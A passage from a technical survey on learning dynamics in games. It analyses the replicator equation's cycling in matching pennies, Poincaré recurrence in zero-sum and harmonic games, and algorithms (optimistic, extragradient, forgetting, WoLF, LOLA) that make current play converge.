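| How fast does play converge? | Yes | Alternatives vanish in finite time, exponentially or as a power of time, depending on the penalty |
| What step sizes work? | Yes | Any fixed step for exponential weights with exact payoffs; the proof for payoff-only feedback uses shrinking steps |
| How much noise is tolerable? | Yes | Observation errors of any size, but only limited shocks to growth |
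| How far from the equilibrium does play rest? | Yes | At distance zero if exploration dies out; otherwise farther away the smaller the payoff gap |
| Which of several strict equilibria will play reach? | No | The basins depend on the rule and its step size |
| Can play get stuck at a profile that is not an equilibrium? | No | Rules that lock into any pure profile also pass |
| What happens if there is no strict equilibrium? | No | No payoff gap pulls play back |

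Learning algorithms can't be ranked by their behavior near a strict equilibrium alone. Bravo and Mertikopoulos find that, with noisy observations, a large and constant learning rate gives the fastest convergence to a strict equilibrium. But to minimize regret against opponents whose play may change unpredictably, the learning rate should shrink in proportion to 1/√t. With a large constant rate, a learner reacts too strongly to its observations when the best reply keeps changing.

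## Matching pennies under the replicator equation

In matching pennies, the best reply keeps changing because the two players want opposite things. Once the row player learns to match, the column player gains by switching, and the row player has to learn again. Under the replicator equation, their strategies cycle around the equilibrium without converging to it or drifting away, but each player's strategy averaged over time does converge to it.

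### The equations and their equilibrium

Let x be the row player's probability of heads and y the column player's. Heads earns the row player y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1 and tails earns the negative of that, so heads leads tails by 2(2y − 1). For the column player, heads leads tails by −2(2x − 1). The two-population equations are therefore

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1),

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

If both players use both sides of the coin, play is at rest only at (1/2, 1/2), the game's single equilibrium. For small deviations u = x − 1/2 and v = y − 1/2, the equations become

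du/dt ≈ v, dv/dt ≈ −u.

The eigenvalues are +i and −i, and the solutions of this linear system are circles with a period of 2π.

The linear approximation doesn't tell us whether the actual orbits are closed. The terms it leaves out are tiny near the equilibrium, but they act during every turn and their effects can add up. For example, the equations

du/dt = v − cu(u² + v²), dv/dt = −u − cv(u² + v²)

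have the same linear approximation whatever the constant c. But the distance r from the center follows dr/dt = −cr³, so play spirals inward if c is positive and outward if c is negative. With purely imaginary eigenvalues, we need an exact argument.

### A conserved quantity

The argument uses the product P = x(1 − x)y(1 − y). By the chain rule,

d/dt ln[x(1 − x)] = (1 − 2x)/(x(1 − x)) · dx/dt = −2(2x − 1)(2y − 1),

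d/dt ln[y(1 − y)] = (1 − 2y)/(y(1 − y)) · dy/dt = +2(2x − 1)(2y − 1).

The two rates add up to zero, so P keeps its starting value forever.

P reaches its maximum of 1/16 at the equilibrium and is zero on the edges of the square of possible states. Because ln P is strictly concave, the states with any given value of P between 0 and 1/16 form a single closed curve around the equilibrium. The curve contains no rest point, so play goes all the way around it in finite time and then repeats exactly. The equilibrium is therefore neutrally stable.

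### Following one orbit

Suppose the row player starts at 50% heads and the column player at 90%, so that P = 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225. Because P stays constant, whenever one player is at 50%, the other must be at 10% or 90%. Each player's probability of heads therefore swings between 10% and 90%.

At the start the column player mostly shows heads, so the row player shifts towards heads. As soon as x exceeds 1/2, heads becomes a losing choice for the column player, and y begins to fall. The two probabilities are equal at about 0.82, and then play reaches (0.9, 0.5). The row player now mostly shows heads, so the column player keeps shifting towards tails. The row player follows, and play passes through (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5) before returning to (0.5, 0.9).

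The row player's expected payoff, (2x − 1)(2y − 1), rises to 0.4 in the first quarter of the cycle, falls to −0.4 in the second, and repeats this pattern in the second half. She wins a total of about 0.51 in the first quarter and loses the same amount in the second.

A full cycle takes

4 ∫ dφ/√(1 − k² sin²φ), from φ = 0 to π/2, with k² = 1 − 16P.

Near the equilibrium, k is close to zero, so the period is close to 2π, or about 6.28. The orbit from (0.5, 0.9) takes about 7.98 units of time. An orbit on which the probabilities swing between 1% and 99% takes about 12.1, and one on which they swing between 0.1% and 99.9% takes about 16.6. Wider orbits take longer because a strategy that has become rare takes time to grow back.

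### Why the averages converge

For the row player, the log-ratio identity gives

d/dt ln(x/(1 − x)) = 4(y − 1/2).

Integrating from 0 to T and dividing by 4T, we get

average of y − 1/2 = [change in ln(x/(1 − x))]/(4T).

The row player's log-odds thus determine the column player's average. On this orbit they start at 0 and stay between −ln 9 and ln 9, so the average of y is within 0.55/T of one half. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, the average of x is within 1.1/T of one half. Over any complete cycle, both averages are exactly one half.

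Over a complete cycle, the players' choices are uncorrelated, which the averages of x and y alone do not establish. The row player's payoff is −1/2 times the rate of change of ln[x(1 − x)]. This logarithm returns to its starting value at the end of the cycle, so her payoff averages zero. Because x and y also average 1/2 each, each of the four combinations of heads and tails has an average probability of 1/4.

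Total regret also stays bounded but does not converge. On this orbit the row player's total regret swings between 0 and ln 1.8 (about 0.59), and the column player's between 0 and ln 9 (about 2.20), so each player's average regret over time goes to zero. After 1,000 units of time, neither player has more than 0.0022 of regret per unit of time, yet both still swing between 10% and 90% heads. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, prove a similar bound for every FTRL rule in continuous time. If the learner starts with all scores at zero, total regret never exceeds the difference between the largest and smallest values of the penalty.

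### What the averages are good for

Vanishing regret is a guarantee about earnings against any opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, it also provides a way to compute an equilibrium. If two learners play each other for time T, the most they could together gain by deviating from their average strategies is the sum of their total regrets divided by T. On the orbit above this is at most 2.8/T, so after 280 units of time the averages are an equilibrium to within 0.01.

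Neither fact means that a player's current strategy is safe. A row player who fixes her strategy at the state (0.9, 0.5) loses an average of 0.8 per round to an opponent who always shows tails.

Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disc Game Dynamics* that someone running a simulation can average over time afterwards, but that long records of real populations are expensive, and the resulting average doesn't describe the population at any particular time. They consider averaging across many separate populations instead, but object that this requires either special starting points or dynamics that visit all states in the right proportions. In matching pennies, it is enough for pairs of learners to start on a range of different orbits. Wider orbits take longer, so the pairs drift out of step, and the average across them at a single moment approaches one half in the long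 run, although no pair has settled. Pairs that all start at the same point stay in step forever, so averaging across them doesn't help.

Papadimitriou and Piliouras, in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, object to time averages more generally. They argue that if a game is a kind of experiment, we should want to know its actual outcomes. They propose defining outcomes as the states that play keeps returning to, even after small disturbances. By this standard, both strict equilibria of a simple coordination game are outcomes, but its mixed equilibrium is not. In matching pennies every state is an outcome, which describes the motion correctly but doesn't help predict what the players will be doing at a given time.

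### Larger zero-sum games

The conserved quantity has a counterpart in every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium (p, q). Hofbauer and Sigmund give it in a form equivalent to

H = Σᵢ pᵢ ln xᵢ + Σⱼ qⱼ ln yⱼ.

Since B = −A in a zero-sum game, the replicator equation gives

dH/dt = (p·Ay − x·Ay) + (x·Ay − x·Aq) = p·Ay − x·Aq.

At an interior equilibrium, each player's strategy makes the other indifferent among all strategies, so p·Ay and x·Aq both equal p·Aq for every x and y. Their difference is therefore zero, and H is constant. In matching pennies, H is half the logarithm of P.

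H also gives a measure of distance from the equilibrium. The Kullback–Leibler divergence Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/xᵢ) measures how far x is from p and is zero only when they are equal. The two players' divergences add up to a constant minus H, so the total distance from the equilibrium never changes. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) treats this distance as the energy of a mechanical system without friction. In matching pennies, the two players' log-odds act like position and momentum, and near the equilibrium they move like those of a pendulum with a small swing.

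With more strategies, a constant H no longer forces orbits to close, though they still repeat in a weaker sense. Rock-paper-scissors with two populations has four independent shares, so fixing H leaves three dimensions for orbits to move in. Hofbauer and Sigmund cite work from 2002 in which Sato and colleagues found chaotic play in a version of this game.

### Poincaré recurrence

Play is Poincaré recurrent if, from almost every starting point, it returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume. Henri Poincaré showed in 1890, in his work on the motion of three bodies under gravity, that motion is recurrent in this sense if it preserves volume and its orbits stay bounded.

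To prove this, let U be a small region of starting points, and let N be the set of points in U that never return to U at times τ, 2τ, 3τ and so on. The images of N at these times cannot overlap, because running time backwards from an overlap would give a point of N that had returned to U. The images all have the same volume as N and lie in one bounded region. Infinitely many separate regions of equal positive volume don't fit into a bounded region, so N has zero volume. Almost every point of U therefore returns at least once. Repeating the argument with larger and larger τ shows that it returns infinitely often, and taking smaller and smaller regions U shows that it comes arbitrarily close to where it started.

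As the argument against attracting mixed equilibria showed, the replicator equation with separate populations preserves volume when we measure states by their log-ratios. This is true of every game, including the stag hunt, where play converges. The second condition, that the log-ratios stay bounded, depends on the game. They grow without bound as play approaches a strict equilibrium. In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium they stay bounded, because H is constant and this keeps every share above some positive level. If xᵢ went to zero, pᵢ ln xᵢ would go to minus infinity, and no other term in H could offset it.

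The theorem gives little idea of how long a return takes. The proof only shows that some point of U returns within a number of steps equal to the volume of the whole region divided by that of U. If each player has ten strategies, the state has 18 dimensions, so halving the width of U to require a closer return multiplies this bound by 2¹⁸, or about 260,000. A recurrent system of this size may not visibly repeat itself within any practical length of time.

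### Which zero-sum games recur

Piliouras and Shamma proved in 2014 that the replicator equation is recurrent in two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, and in networks of players who each play such games with their neighbors. Mertikopoulos and colleagues extended this to every FTRL rule in continuous time, even if the players use different penalties. They replace H with a sum over the players. Each player's term is the largest value of x·S − h(x) over all mixed strategies x, minus p·S, where S is the player's vector of scores, h is the penalty, and p is the player's equilibrium strategy. This sum stays constant for the same reason H does.

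The penalty changes the shape of the orbits. With the quadratic penalty, play from (0.5, 0.9) in matching pennies moves in a circle of radius 0.4, while the replicator orbit bulges slightly towards the corners. Under the same penalty, if play starts more than 1/2 away from the equilibrium, it reaches the edge of the square in finite time, and one player shows only one side of the coin until the scores have shifted enough for that player to use the other side again.

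The dynamics also remain recurrent if we multiply one player's payoffs by a positive constant. In matching pennies with doubled payoffs for the row player, the conserved product becomes x(1 − x)[y(1 − y)]². From (0.5, 0.9), the column player's y still swings between 0.1 and 0.9, but the row player's x now swings between about 0.03 and 0.97.

These results don't cover a single population playing a symmetric zero-sum game against itself. That case corresponds to two populations that start out identical, and the set of such starts has zero volume, so all of them could be exceptions. Boone and Piliouras (2019) prove in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* that a single population playing such a game is recurrent if and only if the game has an interior equilibrium. One population preserves volume in log-ratio coordinates only if its game is zero-sum, up to constants added to the columns of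 the payoff matrix. Hawk-Dove is not such a game, so its mixed equilibrium can attract.

If a zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, play approaches the edge of the state space. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that strategies that no equilibrium uses die out, and that play then keeps moving among the remaining strategies. When the only equilibrium is pure, only its strategies remain, so play converges to it. Such an equilibrium is always strict, because in a zero-sum game any strategy that no equilibrium uses earns strictly less at some equilibrium, and here there is only one.

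Boone and Piliouras illustrate the in-between case by adding a fourth action, "fork", to one-population rock-paper-scissors. Fork loses 10 to each of the other three, so it dies out, and the only equilibrium is an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors. Play converges to this equilibrium if all four actions start at 25%, but approaches a closed orbit if rock, paper, scissors and fork start in the proportions 3:5:4:4.

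We can find the orbit from the log-ratio identity. Rock, paper and scissors each earn 10 against fork, so fork doesn't affect their payoffs relative to one another. Their relative proportions therefore follow ordinary rock-paper-scissors, only more slowly while fork is common, and the product of these proportions never changes. For the second start the product is 1/4 × 5/12 × 1/3 = 5/144, which puts play on an orbit where each action swings between about 24% and 43%. The first start converges only because the three proportions start exactly equal.

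### Harmonic games

Some zero-sum games have strict equilibria, which attract, and some games that are not zero-sum cycle as matching pennies does, so being zero-sum is not quite the property that causes recurrence. Candogan and colleagues proposed a different classification, in which every game is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game. In a potential game, whenever a player switches strategy, a single function of all the players' strategies changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. In a harmonic game, the players' incentives to deviate cancel out at every pure profile.

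A game is harmonic if each strategy of each player can be given a positive weight so that, at every pure profile, the weighted payoff changes from switching add up to zero. The sum covers every player and every other strategy that player could switch to, and each change in the player's payoff is multiplied by the weight of the new strategy. Matching pennies is harmonic with equal weights, since at every pure profile one player would gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2.

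An inspection game needs unequal weights. Checking on a worker gains the inspector 3 if the worker is cheating and loses her 1 if the worker is honest. Cheating gains the worker 1 if nobody checks and loses him 3 if the inspector does. Give checking and cheating weight 1, and trusting and honest work weight 3. If the inspector checks a cheating worker, she would lose 3 by trusting him and he would gain 3 by being honest, and both of these switches have weight 3, so they cancel. The other three profiles work out in the same way. In equilibrium she checks a quarter of the time and he cheats a quarter of the time, in proportion to the weights. If x is the probability of checking and y of cheating, the replicator equation conserves

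x(1 − x)³ y(1 − y)³.

In *A geometric decomposition of finite games*, Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024) proved that the replicator equation is recurrent in harmonic games with equal weights, for any number of players. Their proof measures distance so that a given change in a strategy's share counts for more when the strategy is rare. Under this measure, each player always moves in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest. In a potential game, all these movements increase the same function. The players' combined motion preserves volume, as measured by this distance, if and only if the game is harmonic with equal weights.

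Later the same year, *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) extended recurrence to all harmonic games and all FTRL rules in continuous time. Two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium are harmonic, so this covers the earlier two-player results. For the replicator equation, the conserved quantity is the product of all the players' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, which gives P in matching pennies. The paper calls it debatable whether players whose strategies keep returning to where they began have learned anything, despite their bounded regret.

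Most games have both a potential and a harmonic part, and we can't predict how they behave from the decomposition alone, because the paths of play don't add up the way the payoffs do. In simulations of such mixtures in the first of these papers, recurrence breaks down as the potential part grows.

### Why no measure of progress exists

Near a strict equilibrium, the share of the equilibrium strategy rises steadily, so we can tell from current play how far learning has progressed. Recurrence rules out any such measure. Suppose some continuous function F of current play never falls, and rises by δ > 0 during the first unit of time along a recurrent path. F then stays at least δ above its starting value. But the path eventually returns so close to its starting point that F, being continuous, must be within δ/2 of its starting value, which is a contradiction. F is therefore constant along every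 recurrent path, and by continuity along all other paths too. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues draw this conclusion for symmetric zero-sum games and reject the view that evolution climbs towards some objective.

In matching pennies, any continuous function that never falls along any orbit is a function of P, so it never rises either. A natural measure of progress is the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best reply, |2x − 1| + |2y − 1|, which is zero only at the equilibrium. On the orbit from (0.5, 0.9), this sum rises from 0.8 to about 1.26 and falls back to 0.8 four times in every cycle. Someone who checked it only while it was falling would wrongly conclude that the players were approaching equilibrium.

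The argument applies only to functions of current play. The distance between the average strategies and the equilibrium does shrink in the long run, because an average depends on the whole history. Learners return to the same strategies after every cycle, so it is impossible to tell from their current strategies whether they have completed one cycle or a thousand.

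## What learning algorithms do in matching pennies

An algorithm that learns in rounds can't follow the closed orbits of the replicator equation exactly. Near a strict equilibrium, small errors hardly matter because the payoff gap pulls play back. Matching pennies has no such gap, so small errors in the same direction add up. Among learning rules that all converge near a strict equilibrium, some therefore spiral outward in matching pennies, some keep circling and some converge.

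### Exponential weights spirals outward

Let u = ln(x/(1 − x)) be the row player's log-odds of heads and v = ln(y/(1 − y)) the column player's. Under exponential weights with step size γ, one round changes them to

new u = u + 2γ(2y − 1), new v = v − 2γ(2x − 1).

The replicator equation keeps the product P = x(1 − x)y(1 − y) constant. Let W = −ln P. As a function of u and v, W is strictly convex, with its minimum at the equilibrium and slopes 2x − 1 and 2y − 1. If we multiply each slope by the change in that coordinate and add, we get

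2γ(2x − 1)(2y − 1) − 2γ(2y − 1)(2x − 1) = 0,

so each step points along the tangent to the level curve of W. The replicator path bends to follow the curve, but a round of learning goes straight on. The tangent lies outside the curve everywhere except at the point of contact, so W rises in every round unless play is exactly at the equilibrium.

Near the equilibrium, 2x − 1 is about u/2 and 2y − 1 about v/2. The update becomes

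new u ≈ u + γv, new v ≈ v − γu,

and the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of √(1 + γ²) per round. With γ = 0.1, it doubles in about 139 rounds. A full turn takes 63 rounds and ends 37% farther out. A step size of 0.01 only delays this, to about 13,900 rounds per doubling.

In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved that exponential weights moves away from the equilibrium and toward the boundary in every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. They measured distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in matching pennies is W/2 minus a constant. Their result also holds when the players use different step sizes, when step sizes decrease, and for other FTRL penalties. In *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, Cheung (2018) independently proved the result for constant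 step sizes. He also showed that with small step sizes and a unique interior equilibrium, no fixed set of strategies dies out. At least two probabilities keep falling arbitrarily close to zero and recovering.

Decreasing steps help only if they shrink fast enough. With γ = 1/√n in round n, the distance near the center grows by a factor of √(n + 1) over n rounds, which is unbounded. If the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, W stays bounded and play ends up circling the center at a greater distance than where it started.

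With a constant step, the outward movement slows far from the center. There, W rises by about 2γ each time a player switches from mostly heads to mostly tails or back, and the switches are about W/(2γ) rounds apart, so after n rounds W is roughly γ√(8n). With γ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the probability of the rarer side falls below one in ten billion at its lowest.

The time averages still approach one half. Adding up the updates gives

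average of y − 1/2 = (change in u)/(4γn),

and u is never larger than W in size, so the error is at most about 0.7/√n, whatever the step size. After 10,000 rounds that is 0.7 percentage points. This estimate is specific to matching pennies. As Cheung points out, the usual proof that averages converge uses a step size chosen to suit the number of rounds, and with a fixed step it limits average regret only to a multiple of γ. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) closes this gap for gradient descent in all zero-sum games with two strategies per player, where regret per round goes to zero with a fixed step even though play diverges.

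### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each player chooses a best reply to the opponent's past frequencies. In matching pennies, that reply is always pure except when there is a tie, so current play jumps between corners forever.

Suppose both players show heads in the first round, and an indifferent player repeats her last action. The column player switches to tails, and the row player follows two rounds later. Both show tails for four rounds before the column player switches back to heads. The players spend 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 rounds in successive combinations of actions, and each later stay is two rounds longer than the last. The same player wins every round of a stay, and the winner alternates from one stay to the next.

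The averages converge because the stays grow slowly. After n rounds the longest stay is about 2√n rounds, so neither player's frequency of heads is more than about 1/√n from one half, or one percentage point after 10,000 rounds. George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951, and in the same year Julia Robinson proved that its averages converge in every two-player zero-sum game.

The averages converge much faster under optimistic fictitious play, in which each player counts the opponent's latest action twice when choosing a best reply. From the same start as above, the players never stay at one pair of actions for more than two rounds, and play repeats every eight rounds. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism Without Regularization*, proved that the players' total regret stays bounded under this rule in every zero-sum game with two strategies per player and a unique interior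 equilibrium. The averages therefore approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the ordinary rule. Under both rules, each player still uses a pure strategy in every round.

### Taking turns

In the rules so far, both players update at the same moment. Suppose instead that the row player updates first, and the column player responds to her new strategy:

new u = u + 2γ(2y − 1), new v = v − 2γ(2 × new x − 1).

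Each half of the round shifts one player's log-odds by an amount that depends only on the other player's, so the full round preserves area in these coordinates. The equilibrium therefore can't attract, by the volume argument. Play doesn't drift outward from it either for small deviations, because u² + γuv + v² stays constant. Instead, play moves around a slightly tilted ellipse close to the replicator orbit.

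Lazarsfeld and colleagues cite a 2024 result that total regret under alternating FTRL grows no faster than T^(1/5) over T rounds if the step size is small enough. They show that alternation does not help fictitious play in the same way, since its regret in matching pennies still grows at least as fast as √T from nearly all starting points.

Alternation is easy to arrange in a simulation, but sellers who set prices independently, for example, have nobody to enforce the turns.

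### Noise

The learners so far know the exact average payoff of each side of the coin against the opponent's current strategy. If they instead see only which side the opponent showed, their strategies change even when they start at the equilibrium. With γ = 0.1, one round of exponential weights shifts each player's log-odds of heads by 0.2, moving the probability from 50% to 55% or 45%.

Random shifts raise W on average because W is convex, and a convex function gains more from a move in one direction than it loses from an equal move in the other. In continuous time, let s² be the variance per unit of time of the error in the difference between a player's two scores. If the errors are independent and equally large for both players, W rises at the expected rate

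s²[x(1 − x) + y(1 − y)].

This rate is s²/2 at the equilibrium and falls toward zero at the corners.

Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, studied the same effect for a large family of FTRL rules that keep every probability positive. They proved that in any game, at any level of noise, each player comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy in finite time. Under mild conditions on the penalty, play can settle only at a pure equilibrium, so it never settles in matching pennies, which has none.

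The theorem gives little idea of how soon a player gets close to a pure strategy. For exponential weights, the bound on the expected time to come within ε of one grows exponentially in 1/ε². Cauvin and colleagues also do not show that play converges to the boundary of the strategy space, and no single corner or edge attracts play by itself. In harmonic games, such as matching pennies, they find that the expected time to leave a neighborhood of the boundary is infinite, but individual paths can still return to the middle.

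### Optimistic updates

To see how to reverse the spiral, imagine learners who could base each update on the payoffs of the coming round. Near the equilibrium, they would follow

new u = u + γ × new v, new v = v − γ × new u.

The reverse of this update, which takes the new values back to the old, is exponential weights circling in the opposite direction. The old distance is therefore √(1 + γ²) times the new one, so play moves inward.

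Nobody can observe the coming round's payoffs, but a learner can guess that they will change by as much as they did last time. The guess is twice the latest payoff minus the one before. Optimistic exponential weights uses this guess:

uₙ₊₁ = uₙ + 2γ[2(2yₙ − 1) − (2yₙ₋₁ − 1)],

and the column player does the same with the opposite sign.

For small deviations we can combine the two log-odds into one complex number, z = u + iv. Ordinary exponential weights multiplies z by 1 − iγ in each round. The optimistic rule gives

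zₙ₊₁ = (1 − 2iγ)zₙ + iγzₙ₋₁.

Solutions of the form λⁿ must satisfy λ² = (1 − 2iγ)λ + iγ, so

λ = ½[1 − 2iγ ± √(1 − 4γ²)].

When γ is below 1/2, the larger solution has squared size ½[1 + √(1 − 4γ²)], which is about 1 − γ². The distance from the equilibrium therefore shrinks by a factor of about 1 − γ²/2 per round. With γ = 0.1, it halves in about 137 rounds, almost the same time that ordinary exponential weights takes to double it. Convergence gets faster as γ increases to 1/2. When γ is above 1/√3, or about 0.58, the guess overshoots and play moves away from the equilibrium.

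Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that current play under optimistic exponential weights converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues later showed that the convergence is linear, meaning that the distance to equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round. That factor depends on the game and can be extremely close to 1.

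Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, explain the delay with an energy that plays the role of W in any zero-sum game with a unique interior equilibrium. Optimistic updates lower this energy, but near the edge of the strategy space it is almost flat in the direction the strategies move, so each round lowers it very little. They proved that the Kullback–Leibler divergence shrinks at a rate of order exp(−1/δ) per round, where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, and that no better dependence on δ is possible.

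This is because orbits around an equilibrium near the edge pass very close to the edge. Suppose each player's equilibrium strategy uses one side of the coin 10% of the time, and both players start at 50%. The replicator orbit from this start takes the rarer side's probability down to about 1 in 40,000, and optimistic learners follow this orbit closely at first. If the equilibrium probability is 5%, the orbit goes down to about 1 in 20 billion. Matching pennies, where δ is 1/2, is therefore the easiest case of its kind.

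No single convergence rate for optimistic learners' current strategies holds across all games. Lazarsfeld and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that, for any number of rounds, there is a zero-sum game with two strategies per player in which optimistic learners are still far from equilibrium at the end. For such games, they prove a weaker guarantee that the smallest duality gap in the first T rounds is at most of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. The duality gap is the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best reply.

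### Extragradient

Extragradient methods use a trial update instead of a guess. Both players update tentatively, observe the payoffs at the resulting strategies, and then use those payoffs to make the real update from their original strategies. In matching pennies, each real update near the center multiplies the distance from it by √(1 − γ² + γ⁴), again about 1 − γ²/2. Each update needs two sets of payoffs, and the method works only if both players make the trial update together.

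Legacci and colleagues treated optimistic updates and extragradient as two versions of one method. They proved that, with suitable step sizes, both converge to a Nash equilibrium from any starting point in every harmonic game, and that each player's total regret stays bounded.

### Forgetting

A learner who gradually forgets old payoffs also converges. Suppose her log-odds lose a fraction γτ of their value in each round before she adds the new payoffs. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, the distance is then multiplied by

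√((1 − γτ)² + γ²),

which is below 1 if τ is more than about γ/2. With γ = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, she forgets 1% per round and the distance halves in 139 rounds. If she forgets 10% per round, it halves in seven.

The same rule describes a learner who values randomness for its own sake, acting as if her payoff included τ times the entropy of her strategy. Play converges to the same point as under Q-learning at temperature τ.

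In matching pennies this causes no error, because the equilibrium is already the most random strategy. If the row player instead wins 3 rather than 1 when both show heads, and the column player loses 3, both players show heads a third of the time in equilibrium. With τ = 1, play settles with the row player showing heads 47% of the time and the column player 31%. With τ = 0.1, the figures are 34.6% and 32.3%. The error is roughly proportional to τ when τ is small.

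The designer therefore has to trade speed against accuracy. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews two ways to make this trade. If we know the number of rounds T in advance, we can set τ so that the duality gap in the last round is of order (log T)/T. If we don't, we can let τ shrink over time, but the known bound on the gap is then only about T^(−1/4).

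Forgetting also helps when observations are noisy. In *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) compare two simple games in which players follow noisy gradients of their payoffs. In the first, a bilinear game with the same circular motion as matching pennies, the expected squared distance from equilibrium grows without limit. In the second, each player's payoff also falls with the square of their own distance from equilibrium, and the expected squared distance levels off at σ², the variance of the noise per unit of time in each coordinate. The entropy term gives a forgetful learner a similar pull toward the resting point.

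### Learning fast when losing

Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed another fix in 2002, called "win or learn fast". A player learns slowly while her current strategy earns more than the equilibrium strategy would against the same opponent, and quickly while it earns less.

In matching pennies the equilibrium strategy always earns zero, so one player is winning whenever the other is losing. Let the winner learn at speed a and the loser at a higher speed b. Start at u = 0 and v = V, where the row player is about to win for a quarter turn. Near the equilibrium,

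du/dt = av, dv/dt = −bu,

which keeps bu² + av² constant. When v reaches zero, u is therefore V√(a/b), which is less than V. The row player then starts losing, the speeds change places, and the next quarter turn shrinks the distance by the same factor. If the loser learns twice as fast as the winner, each full turn reduces the distance to a quarter.

To use this rule, a player must know whether she is winning, which in general requires knowing the equilibrium. In Bowling and Veloso's practical version, she compares her current strategy with her average strategy instead.

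### Anticipating the opponent's update

A learner can also predict how the opponent will learn and take that into account, as in LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017.

Let p = 2x − 1 and q = 2y − 1, so that the row player earns pq and the column player −pq. A column player who follows his gradient with step η changes q by −ηp. If the row player expects this, she maximizes

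p(q − ηp) = pq − ηp²

and so moves p in the direction q − 2ηp. The extra term −2ηp pulls her toward the equilibrium. If both players do this in continuous time, play spirals inward at the rate 2η. A player who takes the predicted change as given, and ignores her own influence on it, gets half as strong a pull.

This repair requires more information than the others because she needs to know the opponent's payoffs and step size. It can also make her worse off against an opponent who isn't learning. If he shows heads with probability 0.6 in every round, q is 0.2, and her best reply is to show heads every time, which earns 0.2 per round. With η = 0.5, she instead stops at p = 0.2 and earns 0.04 per round.

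### Turning averages into current play

Cai and colleagues found a way to make current play converge whenever average play does. Each learner privately runs an ordinary learning rule and plays the running average of the strategies it recommends. If everyone does this, current play equals the time average of play under the original rule.

The difficulty is that the rule needs to know the payoffs against the opponent's recommended strategy, and she sees only the payoffs against his average. She can recover the missing payoffs because they are linear in his strategy. If gₜ is the payoff vector she observes in round t, the one she needs is

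t × gₜ − (t − 1) × gₜ₋₁.

Suppose the column player's rule recommends 90% heads in the first round and 50% in the second. He plays the average of the recommendations so far, which is 90% and then 70%. The row player therefore sees heads pay 1.6 more than tails in the first round and 0.8 more in the second. She computes 2 × 0.8 − 1.6 = 0, which is the difference she would have seen in the second round if he had played the recommended 50%.

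Cai and colleagues prove that under optimistic exponential weights, the duality gap after T rounds is at most of order (log d)/T, where d is the number of strategies. For matching pennies, their bound implies a gap below 0.01 after about 555 rounds.

The method relies on every player following it, since otherwise the recovered payoffs are no longer the ones required by the rule. Cai and colleagues suggest that a player track her regret and switch to a standard no-regret rule if that regret grows too large. The formula also multiplies any error in gₜ by t. When players see only their own payoffs, they must repeat each strategy many times to estimate gₜ accurately, and the guaranteed rate falls to about T^(−1/5).

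### How much the players need to observe

The table gives the best proved rates for the duality gap that hold in every two-player zero-sum game, leaving out logarithmic factors and the number of strategies. The last column shows roughly how many rounds current play needs to reach a gap of 0.01 if the constant in the rate is 1.

| What each player observes | Averages | Current play | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
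| Payoff of every strategy against the opponent's current mix | 1/T | 1/T | 100 |
| Own payoff and the opponent's action | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Own payoff only | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/4) | 100 million |

Côme Fiegel and colleagues proved in 2025 that the slow rate in the last row is unavoidable if the guarantee is to hold with high probability and the players can't communicate. A player who has to play well in every round can't experiment much to find out what her other strategies earn. A guarantee about averages allows more experiments, because a few bad rounds barely affect an average.

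*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that reaches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, in every round and without knowing the number of rounds in advance. Each player estimates payoffs from her own results, as in bandit learning near a strict equilibrium. She also adds a penalty −τ Σ ln xᵢ, whose weight τ shrinks at about the rate t^(−1/4). The penalty keeps every strategy in use and makes the game easier to solve, as entropy does for a forgetful learner. Fiegel and colleagues didn't compute the constants, but they expect these to be large in theory and reasonable in practice.

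Seeing the opponent's action removes most of the difficulty. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026), the players estimate the whole payoff matrix from the actions and payoffs they see. At intervals that double in length, they solve the estimated game with a similar penalty added, then play that solution until the next update. Their strategies don't spiral between updates because neither player reacts to the other during that time.

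### Is averaging enough?

Averaging is enough if we only want to compute an equilibrium. It is also enough if we plan to deploy a single policy after training, as long as we deploy the average. Cai and colleagues point out that any no-regret rule can meet a guarantee that covers only the last round by playing its average strategy in that round.

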